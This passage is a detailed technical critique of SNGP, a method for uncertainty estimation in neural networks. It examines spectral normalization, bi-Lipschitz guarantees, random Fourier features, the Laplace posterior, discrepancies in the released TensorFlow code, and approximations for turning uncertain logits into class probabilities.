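SNGP does not use the definition in any calculation, so the error does not affect its predictions. The design depends more on a limit that Liu and colleagues derive in an appendix. If the hidden layers preserve distances and the output layer is a GP with an RBF kernel, the GP returns to its prior as an input moves away from all the training data, and the predicted probabilities approach the uniform distribution.

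### What residual blocks guarantee

The limit requires two things of the network. The output layer has to respond to distances between hidden features, as an RBF GP does. The feature map h also has to keep those distances related to the distances between inputs. The formal condition is that h is bi-Lipschitz, which means that there are constants L₁ and L₂, both greater than zero, such that for every pair of inputs

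$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse and is the only one of the two that matters for the limit. The upper bound prevents small input changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the features far.

Many modern networks are chains of residual blocks, and these can satisfy the condition. A residual block adds a learned correction to its input, so that its output is x + g(x). The function g is the residual branch, and the direct path for x is the skip connection. Suppose that the outputs of g for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between those inputs. If α is below 1, the correction is too small to cancel the original difference:

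$$\|x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x - x'\| - \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\|.$$

By the same reasoning, the block increases distances by a factor of at most 1 + α. Each block passes its output to the next, so the factors multiply, and for n blocks

$$(1-\alpha)^n\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Different inputs then always have different features, but the features can be almost identical because the lower factor shrinks quickly with depth. The table is for twelve blocks, the depth of both the network in Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional examples and their main image network, Wide ResNet 28-10.

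| α | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,000 |
| 6 | none | 14 billion |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. If these range from 0 to 1, no two images are more than about 55 units apart. With α = 0.95, the theorem guarantees only that the features of the most distant pair are at least about 10⁻¹⁴ apart. With its usual length scale of 2, SNGP's kernel has effectively the same value at this distance as at zero.

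The worst case occurs, for example, if every branch computes −0.95x, because every block then multiplies its input by 0.05. A trained network may keep its features much farther apart, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### How spectral normalization works

The theorem requires a limit on α for every branch. If a branch is a single layer, g(x) = a(Wx + b), and its activation a never increases distances (ReLU does not), then α is at most the spectral norm of W. This is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Spectral normalization estimates the norm at each training step and, if the estimate λ exceeds a chosen bound c, rescales the matrix:

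$$W \leftarrow \frac{c}{\lambda}\,W \quad \text{if } \lambda > c.$$

Otherwise it leaves the matrix unchanged.

Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would take too long, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v of length one. Each round multiplies v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length one. This turns v toward the direction that W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm from below. For a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, starting from a vector with equal components, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. With c = 0.95, normalization then changes the diagonal entries to 0.95 and 0.32. With c = 6, it leaves the matrix unchanged. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. The weights change little between steps, so each estimate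 can start from the previous vector.

Spectral normalization sets only an upper bound. A matrix of zeros satisfies it, even though it maps every input to the same point. The lower bound comes from the skip connection, so the theorem applies only to networks with skip connections, and only when α is below 1.

In their earlier 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues addressed feature collapse with a gradient penalty, which increases the training loss when the model's output is either too sensitive or too insensitive to its input. Liu and colleagues object that such a two-sided penalty can push a residual branch towards zero, so the block merely copies its input. They also report that it can make training deep residual networks unstable.

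### The bounds used in practice

Liu and colleagues recommend tuning c by trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and choosing the smallest that keeps the original network's predictive performance. The table lists the values they used for four kinds of task. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Task | Network | Bound c | Why the theorem gives no lower bound |
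|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 6 | c is above 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6 | c is above 1 |
| Identifying bacteria from DNA | One convolutional and one dense hidden layer | 10 | c is above 1, and there are no skip connections |
| Recognizing what a chatbot user wants | BERT, pooler layer only | 0.95 | The pooler has no skip connection |

None of these networks has the guarantee. In the Wide ResNet, each branch contains two convolutions, so a bound of 6 on each allows the branch an α of up to 36, even without counting any other layers.

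The pooler is a dense layer near the end of BERT that produces a summary vector of the whole sentence. It has no skip connection, so bounding its spectral norm at 0.95 makes it shrink every distance. Liu and colleagues left BERT's transformer layers unnormalized because they judged that pretraining, in which the model learns to fill in missing words, already makes them preserve distance. They also thought further regularization might harm accuracy and calibration. Distance preservation for text therefore depends mostly on pretraining.

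Batch normalization weakens the control further. It divides each channel of a layer's output by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ. In a trained network, it therefore multiplies differences between inputs by

$$\frac{|\gamma|}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where s² is the channel's variance, estimated during training, and ε is a tiny constant. This factor has no upper limit. With γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 10.

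Batch normalization can also undo spectral normalization. If spectral normalization halves the weights of a convolution just before a batch normalization layer, each channel's standard deviation halves too, and dividing by it restores the original output. This happens to the first convolution in each branch of a standard Wide ResNet, but not to the second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalization and dropout can rescale a layer in unexpected ways, and that their method controls the norm of a convolution only imprecisely. They suggest this is why convolutional layers need larger values of c.

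The 2020 experiments also departed from the theory by applying layer normalization to the hidden features before the GP. This rescales each feature vector to a standard size, so the vectors h and 10h become the same input to the GP. It also keeps the features within a fixed distance of one another, so no input can be arbitrarily far from the training data in the space where the GP measures distance.

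In 2022, Liu and colleagues described strict distance preservation as "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. A tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input and leaves the network too little freedom to classify well, so they aim for approximate preservation and adjust c to balance it against that freedom. This is a reasonable way to tune a classifier, but the theorem does not support it for c = 6, because the lower factor reaches zero at α = 1 and the theorem gives no weaker guarantee for larger values.

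### Downsampling and what survives it

Even a bound below 1 would not make an ordinary image classifier bi-Lipschitz, because the network reduces the number of dimensions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map from one space to another with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. Such a map would have to be continuous and give every input a different output, which a classical theorem of topology rules out. Wide ResNet 28-10 reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. The 2020 version of the residual-block theorem did not mention dimensions, while the 2022 version requires the input and hidden spaces to have the same number of dimensions. The two-dimensional toy examples avoid the problem because their network expands two input values to 128 features.

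This impossibility result covers all possible inputs. Photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, and Liu and colleagues note that distances can be approximately preserved even after a large reduction in dimensions. That is a fair reply for natural images, but an OOD detector may also receive inputs outside that small part.

Smith and colleagues then looked for a weaker property that convolutional networks might have. Networks usually downsample with strided convolutions, which are equivalent to ordinary convolutions followed by discarding some pixels. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel can leave a row of ones, just as it would for a row that was 1 throughout. Downsampling can therefore make fine patterns indistinguishable from coarse ones, but differences in broad shapes and shading (the low frequencies) survive. Smith and colleagues state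 a theorem that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances, up to a positive factor, if its branch has α below 1 and low frequencies dominate the difference between the two inputs.

The theorem is false as stated, and four pixels are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the two inputs are (1, 1, 1, −0.9) and (0, 0, 0, 0), and only the average counts as low-frequency. The average dominates their difference, with a Fourier component of 2.1 compared with 1.9 for each of the others. If the branch is −0.7 times the ReLU of the input, so that α = 0.7, the block maps the first input to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9) and leaves the second at zero. Both outputs have an average of zero, so the low-frequency distance between them is zero. The error is in a lemma that ReLU cannot increase low-frequency distances, since in this example ReLU increases the difference between the averages from 0.525 to 0.75.

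The measurements in the same paper are more useful than the theorem. Smith and colleagues checked whether each branch reduced the low-frequency distance between pairs of images from three datasets. A branch that does this cannot cancel the low-frequency difference that the skip connection carries. The table shows how often the branch reduced the distance in the worst block of each network. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

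| Bound c | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| No normalization | 60% | 86% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 network was a Wide ResNet 28-10, the architecture that Liu and colleagues used, and it passed the test in every block even without spectral normalization. Trained residual networks therefore seem to keep coarse differences between ordinary images, but on CIFAR-10 spectral normalization was not the reason. It did have an effect early in training, when networks with bounds above 1 often failed the test, though they mostly passed it later. The test used only images from the datasets, so it did not measure whether OOD images stay apart from the training data.

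Smith and colleagues also searched for feature collapse directly. Their algorithm starts from a CIFAR-10 image and takes many small steps, each in a direction that barely changes the features. After the image had moved 4.47 units, its features had moved 0.89 units in the network with c = 0.9 and 0.71 in the network with c = 6, so the tighter bound gave only a little protection. When the search was limited to low-frequency changes, the features moved even less (0.63 and 0.50 units), although the theory predicts that such changes are harder to make without moving the features. Low-pass filters after every block made the low-frequency search fail but greatly reduced accuracy.

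Tighter bounds did not improve OOD detection in these networks either. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.869 with c = 0.9 and 0.902 with no normalization.

### Pixel distance and semantic distance

A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly could still be poor at identifying familiar inputs, because a slightly shifted photograph is far from the original in pixel distance. Text can have the opposite problem, since adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the wording but reverses the meaning. The definition of distance awareness allows for this by referring to a "suitable" metric, such as the semantic similarity of two sentences. Spectral normalization, however, acts on ordinary distances between vectors rather than on such a metric.

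Liu and colleagues respond with a proposition that if h preserves surface distance, it also preserves semantic distance, but with looser bounds that depend on how much the two distances disagree for each pair of inputs. This result is weak because the lower bound becomes very small for the sentence with "not" added, and the upper bound becomes very large for the shifted photograph. If the original and shifted images have exactly the same meaning, no finite upper bound is enough. Preserving pixel distance forces the two images' features apart, when a good classifier should bring them together.

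"Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness" acknowledges that spectral normalization gives a looser guarantee than data augmentation can. Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its examples, which teaches it which changes to ignore. Unlike spectral normalization, though, augmentation requires knowing which changes preserve an example's meaning.

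Liu and colleagues also offer an informal explanation that does not need a lower bound. Training keeps increasing the logits of the correct classes, which stretches the features along the few directions that separate those classes. Differences in other directions become relatively negligible, even if they would reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input counteracts this. The explanation provides no guarantee for any particular input, but it could apply even to a network that discards dimensions and has a bound of 6, provided some of its layers would otherwise exceed that bound.

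## 2020: the Gaussian process output layer, step by step

Spectral normalization acts only on the hidden layers. The output layer takes the hidden features h(x) and gives each logit a mean and a variance, as a GP would. SNGP uses random Fourier features to approximate the GP as a linear model with a finite number of weights, then uses a Laplace approximation to give those weights a Gaussian posterior. Both methods were standard by 2020. Liu and colleagues wanted a simple baseline that barely changes how people train a network, rather than a better approximation of the exact GP than earlier methods.

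### Random Fourier features

A linear model fails when no flat boundary separates the classes, as Gundersen (2019) explains in *Random Fourier Features*. A kernel method can draw curved boundaries, but it has to compare each new input with the training points. In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a shortcut: build a feature vector φ(h) of moderate length D whose inner products approximate the kernel, then fit a linear model to φ(h). For an RBF kernel with length scale and amplitude 1, the features are

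$$\phi_j(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(w_j^\top h + b_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, D.$$

The entries of each vector w_j are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and each phase b_j is a uniform draw between 0 and 2π. SNGP draws them once, before training, and never changes them. For a length scale ℓ other than 1, it divides h by ℓ first.

The reason this works is a school identity, 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). Applied to one cosine at two points h and h′, it gives

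$$2\cos(w^\top h + b)\cos(w^\top h' + b) = \cos\!\big(w^\top(h - h')\big) + \cos\!\big(w^\top(h + h') + 2b\big).$$

The random phase makes the last term average to zero. In the other term, wᵀ(h − h′) is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the distance r between the two points. The average cosine of such a variable is exp(−r²/2), which is the RBF kernel. The inner product of φ(h) and φ(h′) is the mean of D independent samples with this average, so it is close to the kernel value.

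One copy has variance ½ + ½(1 − exp(−r²))², which rises from 0.5 for identical points to 1 for distant ones. The typical error of the inner product is therefore between 0.71/√D and 1/√D. With D = 1,024:

| Distance in length scales | Exact kernel value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

At a distance of three length scales, the error is already about three times the value being approximated. Halving the error requires four times as many features, which means sixteen times as many operations in the variance calculation.

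In a one-dimensional regression test in 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the random-feature GP closely followed an exact GP, apart from some periodic artefacts. In preliminary experiments, orthogonal random features, which approximate the kernel more accurately, gave no meaningful improvement, so kernel approximation error is probably not what limits SNGP in practice.

### Training the output weights

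Each class k has a vector β_k of D output weights, and its logit is

$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \phi(h(x))^\top \beta_k.$$

With ten classes and D = 1,024, that makes 10,240 learned weights in addition to the frozen cosines. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/s, where s is the prior precision. Since φ has length close to 1, setting s = 1 gives each logit a prior variance of about 1, which matches a kernel amplitude of 1. In 2022, Liu and colleagues added an adjustable amplitude by multiplying φ by σ.

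Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty from the prior:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i} \;+\; \frac{s}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\beta_k\|^2.$$

p_{i,y_i} is the probability the model gives the correct label of example i. Ordinary gradient descent on small batches adjusts the output weights and the hidden layers together, with gradients passing back through the cosines. With the features held at their final values, the trained output weights are the peak of the posterior.

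In the 2022 paper, the symbol τ is a variance in the prior and the penalty but a precision in the formula for the posterior covariance. The two uses agree only when τ = 1.

The papers and the practice also differ over the penalty on the output weights. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues set it to zero, although their covariance formula still assumes a prior. Without the penalty, the weights can grow large, which matters far from the data. The logit is a finite sum of cosines, so along almost any straight line away from the training data it keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of ‖β‖/√D, and never settles at zero. If D is 1,024 and ‖β‖ is 2.2, the standard deviation is a harmless 0.07. If ‖β‖ is 32, it is 1, and the return to the prior is rough.

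### The Laplace posterior

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak and takes its width from the curvature there. The Gaussian is wider when the peak is flatter, because the data constrain the weights less and many other values would do almost as well.

With two classes, a single logit g = φᵀβ is enough, and the model's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The log loss of one example, viewed as a function of g, has slope p − y, where the label y is 0 or 1. Differentiating again gives a curvature of p(1 − p). Because g is linear in β, the curvature in β is p(1 − p)φφᵀ. Adding this up over the training set, along with the prior precision, gives the inverse of the posterior covariance Σ:

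$$\Sigma^{-1} = s I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \text{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

Every training example adds precision along its feature vector φ_i. A new input whose φ points the same way as many of these vectors gets a low variance. An input whose φ is perpendicular to all of them has a kernel value of zero with every training example, so it keeps the full prior variance.

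Suppose D is 2, the prior precision is 1, and a hundred training points all have φ = (1, 0). If the model gives each of them p = 0.9, then p(1 − p) is 0.09 and the hundred points add 9 to the precision of the first weight. This brings its precision to 10 and its variance to 0.1. The points add nothing to the precision of the second weight, so its variance stays at 1. The output weights are (2.2, 0), since a logit of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a model that fits the labels more closely and gives each training point p = 0.999.

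| Features φ of the new input | Kernel value with the training points | Mean, p = 0.9 | Variance, p = 0.9 | Mean, p = 0.999 | Variance, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 0.91 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 5.5 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At p = 0.9, the variance of an unfamiliar input is ten times that of a familiar one. At p = 0.999, it is only 1.1 times as large, because p(1 − p) has dropped to 0.001 and the hundred points add only 0.1 to the precision. It would take about 9,000 such points to bring the familiar input's variance down to 0.1. A network that fits its labels too well therefore loses most of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

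The high variance correctly reflects uncertainty about the weight. If all hundred labels agree, a weight of 9 fits them hardly any better than a weight of 6, so the data don't settle which is right. But this kind of uncertainty is greatest where the model has seen plenty of examples, and it is much larger than the kind SNGP is meant to measure. The mean still helps, since it falls to zero at (0, 1) in both cases. But at (0.8, 0.6), a mean of 5.5 gives a probability of 0.996 before any correction for variance.

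Training with the penalty that the prior implies would have prevented this. If all hundred labels are positive and s = 1, the penalized loss is lowest when the weight equals 100(1 − p), which gives a weight of 3.36 and p = 0.966. The variance at the training points is then 0.24, about a quarter of the variance at an unfamiliar input. With the penalty at zero, as in the 2020 experiments, the weight keeps growing until training ends.

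Confidence on real datasets can be far higher. *ADS-C* reported a median above 0.99999 for CIFAR-10. If a two-class model gave 50,000 training images a probability of 0.99999, their values of p(1 − p) would add up to only 0.5. With s = 1, any input with a feature vector of length 1 would then have a variance of at least 0.67. A smaller prior precision restores the contrast. With s = 0.001 and p = 0.999, the hundred-point example gives variances of 9.9 at the training points and 1,000 at (0, 1).

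Liu and colleagues defend the Laplace approximation as asymptotically exact, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because the model has a finite number of features. This is only mildly reassuring, since the theorem describes a fixed set of weights and a growing dataset, while a CIFAR-10 model has 10,240 output weights and 50,000 images. The approximation also needs a peak to expand around, and there is none when a linear boundary in φ separates the classes perfectly and the weights have no penalty, because larger weights always fit better. The posterior covers only the output weights, so SNGP treats the hidden layers as certain even though they were trained on the same data.

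### Several classes and one shared covariance

With K classes, the softmax ties the logits together, since raising one probability lowers the others. The curvature of the log loss in the vector of logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The precision matrix for all KD output weights therefore consists of K × K blocks, each of size D × D:

$$H_{kk} = sI + \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad H_{kl} = -\sum_i p_{ik}\,p_{il}\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top \;\;(k \ne l).$$

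For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and D = 1,024, the full matrix has about a trillion entries. Liu and colleagues drop the off-diagonal blocks and invert each H_kk separately, which gives every class its own covariance, Σ_k.

Dropping those blocks makes the variances less accurate, a drawback that the papers do not discuss. Take the hundred-point example again, but with two softmax logits, one per class, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Along the direction (1, 0), the full precision matrix has 10 on its diagonal and −9 off it. Inverting it gives each logit a variance of 0.53, which the separate blocks understate as 0.10. Most of the missing variance is a shift common to both logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. Those depend only on the difference between the logits, which has a variance of 0.105 in the full calculation. The separate blocks overstate this as 0.20 because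 they treat the logits as independent.

A thousand separate covariances for ImageNet would still hold a billion numbers. The 2022 experiments instead used one covariance for all classes, built from the largest class probability p\* of each example:

$$\Sigma^{-1}_{\text{shared}} = sI + \sum_i p_i^*(1 - p_i^*)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

This is a lower bound on the class covariances, although Liu and colleagues call it an upper bound. The function p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and falls off symmetrically on either side. If p\* is at least ½, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − p\*, so its value of p(1 − p) is at most p\*(1 − p\*). If p\* is below ½, all the probabilities lie where the function is increasing, so the largest probability, p\*, again gives the largest value. Each example therefore adds at least as much precision to the shared matrix as to any class's own matrix, and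 inverting a larger precision matrix gives a smaller covariance.

A hundred training points at (1, 0) with three class probabilities show the size of the effect.

| Class | Probability | p(1 − p) | Own variance at (1, 0) | Shared variance at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0819 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The shared variance is right for the favoured class but too small for a class that the model has nearly ruled out. With 1,000 classes, the model has nearly ruled out almost all of them on almost every image. The paper's information-theoretic interpretation, that the shared matrix gives the maximum-entropy member of the family, is backwards because the shared variance is too small for these classes, and a Gaussian with a smaller covariance has lower entropy.

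A single covariance for all classes is still a reasonable choice. The sum grows where training data lie, so the covariance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and tuning the kernel amplitude can correct its overall scale. But it cannot represent different levels of uncertainty for different classes.

### Training, prediction and their costs

Put together, training runs as follows:

1. Draw the vectors w_j and phases b_j, and freeze them.
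2. On each batch, take a gradient step on the hidden layers and the output weights, then apply spectral normalization to the hidden layers.
3. In the last epoch (the last pass over the training set), also add each batch's contribution to the precision matrix.
4. Invert the precision matrix once, at the end.

Strictly, the hidden layers should stay fixed during the last epoch so that every φ_i comes from the same network. Liu and colleagues found that freezing them made no significant difference, most likely because the features hardly change by then.

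For a new input x, the model does the following:

1. Run the network once to get h(x).
2. Compute the D cosines φ.
3. Multiply φ by the output weights to get the mean of each logit.
4. Compute φᵀΣφ to get the variance.

A final formula turns the mean and variance into class probabilities.

An exact GP on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 would need billions of matrix entries and trillions of operations. SNGP's shared precision matrix has about a million entries regardless of dataset size, and inverting it takes roughly a billion operations. Computing the matrix during the last epoch takes time proportional to the number of images.

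At test time, computing the cosines from the 640 hidden features of a Wide ResNet 28-10 takes about 655,000 multiplications. The means then take D multiplications per class, and the variance takes about D², or a million. In 2020, Liu and colleagues reduced the work of computing the cosines for image models by first projecting the features to 128 dimensions with a random Gaussian matrix. They later found that this projection made little difference to performance.

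These counts are small next to a forward pass through a deep network. The 2020 paper also describes the overhead of computing the variance as small, but the times it reports are longer than that description suggests.

| Model | CIFAR-10, ms per image | Chatbot sentences with BERT, ms per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.91 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalization only (DNN-SN) | 5.20 | 17.36 |
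| GP layer only (DNN-GP) | 5.58 | 18.93 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 17.36 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 38.10 | 84.46 |

SNGP took 60% longer than the ordinary network on images and 67% longer on text, but it was still five to six times faster than the ensemble. Some of the extra time probably comes from the implementation. Spectral normalization only rescales weights, so it shouldn't slow a network down after training, yet DNN-SN was much slower than the ordinary network on both tasks.

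### Exact sums, moving averages and resets

There are two ways to build up the precision matrix. The exact method adds every example's contribution once. Liu and colleagues used it in 2022 for CIFAR and for the DNA task. For larger tasks such as ImageNet, and in their 2020 experiments, they used a moving average instead:

$$P_0 = sI, \qquad P_t = m\,P_{t-1} + (1 - m)\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} p_i(1 - p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

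with a discount factor m of 0.999 and s, which they call the ridge factor, equal to 0.001. (The main text of the 2020 paper swaps the roles of m and 1 − m, so m is a small number there.)

Each step multiplies the old matrix, including the ridge, by m, so only 37% of the ridge remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The rest of the matrix tends towards the contribution of one average batch, which is about 195 times smaller than the full sum over the training set for batches of 256 from 50,000 images. Both papers are therefore wrong to state that the matrix converges to the full sum plus the ridge. Apart from the effect of the fading ridge, the ratios between variances at different inputs are preserved, but the overall level of the variances is not. This fits the 2022 paper's observation that the best kernel amplitude depends on which of the two methods built the matrix.

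The exact sum can count the same data more than once if the code updates the matrix throughout training, as is convenient. *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP*, a tutorial from the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, resets the matrix at the start of each epoch. A companion TensorFlow tutorial on BERT explains that the reset prevents this double counting. Without it, 100 epochs would add each example 100 times. In the worked example with p = 0.9, the variance at the training points would drop from 0.1 to about 0.001, while at (0, 1) it would stay at 1. The sum would also include features from early epochs, when the network mapped the same images to quite different places.

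A moving average needs no reset, because the weight on old features shrinks with each update. A reset can even make the estimate worse, since one epoch of 195 steps replaces only 18% of the starting matrix. If s is large, the prior still dominates at the end of the epoch.

### What the released code computes

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) complain in their paper on *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, that existing implementations often have undocumented hyperparameter choices and questionable reproducibility. SNGP's output layer is a fair example. Liu and colleagues published it in edward2, a probabilistic programming library, and TensorFlow distributes a version whose defaults differ from those in the papers in several ways.

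| Setting | Papers | TensorFlow default |
|---|---|---|
| Random features D | 1,024, or 2,048 for BERT | 1,024 |
| Length-scale parameter | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty on output weights | 0 in 2020 | 0.000001 |
| Ridge factor s | 0.001 for moving averages | 1 |
| Discount factor m | 0.999, or an exact sum | 0.999 |
| Weight of each example in the precision | p(1 − p) | 1 |

The change in the last row affects the method most. By default, the TensorFlow code uses a "Gaussian likelihood", which replaces p(1 − p) with 1. The code has an option that uses the logistic weights, but this option raises an error unless the model has a single logit. A classifier with a separate logit for each class cannot use either of the formulas in the papers, so it gets the variance of GP regression on the learned features.

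This simplification may well improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In the hundred-point example, an exact sum with s = 1 gives a precision of 101 along (1, 0), whatever the model's confidence.

| Features φ | Papers, p = 0.9 | Papers, p = 0.999 | Gaussian likelihood, any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

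Fitting the labels too well no longer removes the contrast. However, the variance no longer comes from a Laplace posterior for a classifier, and an ambiguous training example now reduces the variance as much as a clear one.

GitHub users noticed several of these differences and asked whether the original experiments had also used the Gaussian likelihood. The answer affects how to interpret the published results, because the two versions respond very differently to a confident network.

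The same users asked why the code multiplies the variance by the ridge factor after inverting the matrix, a step that appears in neither paper. Ordinary GP regression explains it. If Φ is the matrix of training features, an identity from matrix algebra gives

$$s\,\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + sI)^{-1}\phi \;=\; k(x,x) - k_*^\top(K + sI)^{-1}k_*.$$

The right-hand side is the GP variance formula with a noise variance of s. In the earlier example with one training point and a noise variance of 0.1, the left-hand side at that point is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, as before. In the code, the ridge is therefore a noise variance under a prior of variance 1, while in the papers it is the precision of the prior. The extra multiplication also keeps the variance of a completely unfamiliar input near 1 instead of 1/s.

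Some combinations of defaults work badly. Suppose someone trains on 50,000 images in batches of 256, keeps the default moving average and the default ridge of 1, and copies the tutorial's reset. The TensorFlow code also divides each batch's contribution by the batch size. Even if every image had the same features, (1, 0), the final variances would be 1.00 at (1, 0) and 1.22 at (0, 1), which is hardly any contrast. With the papers' ridge of 0.001, the variances would be 0.006 and 1.22. The tutorial avoids the problem by using the exact sum instead of the moving average.

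The length scale setting is also easy to misread. TensorFlow's documentation gives the kernel as exp(−r²/S), where S is the value the user sets, but the code divides the features by √S before applying standard Gaussian weights, which produces exp(−r²/(2S)). So S is the square of the length scale, and entering 2 gives a length scale of 1.41. If the user turns on layer normalization of the features, the default version of the layer skips this division and S has no effect.

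In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported that performance is not very sensitive to the length scale or to D, and that values of D from 512 to 2,048 were sufficient in most cases. They argue that the length scale matters little because the hidden layers learn to spread the features to suit the kernel. That is plausible, since a network can learn to halve all its feature distances, which has the same effect as doubling ℓ. But they also kept layer normalization on throughout the 2020 experiments. If their code skipped the division as TensorFlow's does, changing the length scale would have had no effect.

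Training may have to pull similar examples much closer together before the kernel can relate them. Two unrelated vectors of 128 standard Gaussian numbers are typically 16 units apart, and at that distance an RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 is about 10⁻⁵⁶. A comment in AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features*, Amazon's version of the layer, suggests multiplying the features by √(2/d), where d is their number of dimensions. The typical distance is then 2 for any d, and the kernel value is 0.14. According to the comment, this scaling works better in practice for features from neural networks, but the code leaves it switched off and uses unscaled Gaussian weights.

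## From uncertain logits to class probabilities, 2017 to 2025

SNGP's output layer gives each logit a mean and a variance, but a classifier has to return probabilities. The natural way to get them is to average the softmax over all the logit values that the model considers plausible. Write a for the vector of K logits, m for their means and V for their covariance matrix, with the variances v₁ to v_K on its diagonal. The averaged probability of class k is

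$$p_k = \int \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}\;\mathcal{N}(a;\, m, V)\, da.$$

This integral has no closed form, even for two classes. Applying the softmax to only the mean logits ignores the variance and usually makes the model too confident. For example, if the gap between two logits is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the average probability of the favoured class is 0.75, but the probability at the average gap of 4 is 0.98.

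### Sampling the logits

The most direct method draws S logit vectors from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, it needs only one forward pass, because it samples after the network has produced the means and variances.

Converting uncertain logits to class probabilities takes a modest share of inference time. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, timed this step on a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Drawing 1,000 samples took 6% to 8% of the inference time, depending on the batch size, while a closed formula took about 1% at most. On a small network with ten classes, one sample took 10% of the inference time for a single image and 1,000 samples took 11%, so nearly all of that time was fixed overhead.

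Averaging over too few samples gives noisy probabilities. For example, if three independent logits have means of 4, 1 and 0 and a variance of 20 each, one class gets nearly all the probability in most samples, so the probability of the class with mean 4 is usually near 0 or 1. Its average over 10 samples is typically off by about 0.13, and over 1,000 samples by about 0.013. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and a closed formula performed similarly for SNGP. They reported results from the formula because it also suits devices on which sampling is impractical.

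### Two classes and the factor π/8

With two classes, only the gap a between the logits matters, and the softmax becomes a sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). There is no exact formula for the sigmoid's average over a Gaussian, but there is one for the average of a similar S-shaped curve, Φ(a), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a. Replacing the sigmoid with this curve gives the probit approximation, which David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen used in 1990 and David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992.

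The factor π/8 comes from matching the slopes of the two curves at zero, where both equal ½. The sigmoid has slope ¼ there and Φ(λa) has slope λ/√(2π), so λ = √(2π)/4 = √(π/8), or about 0.63.

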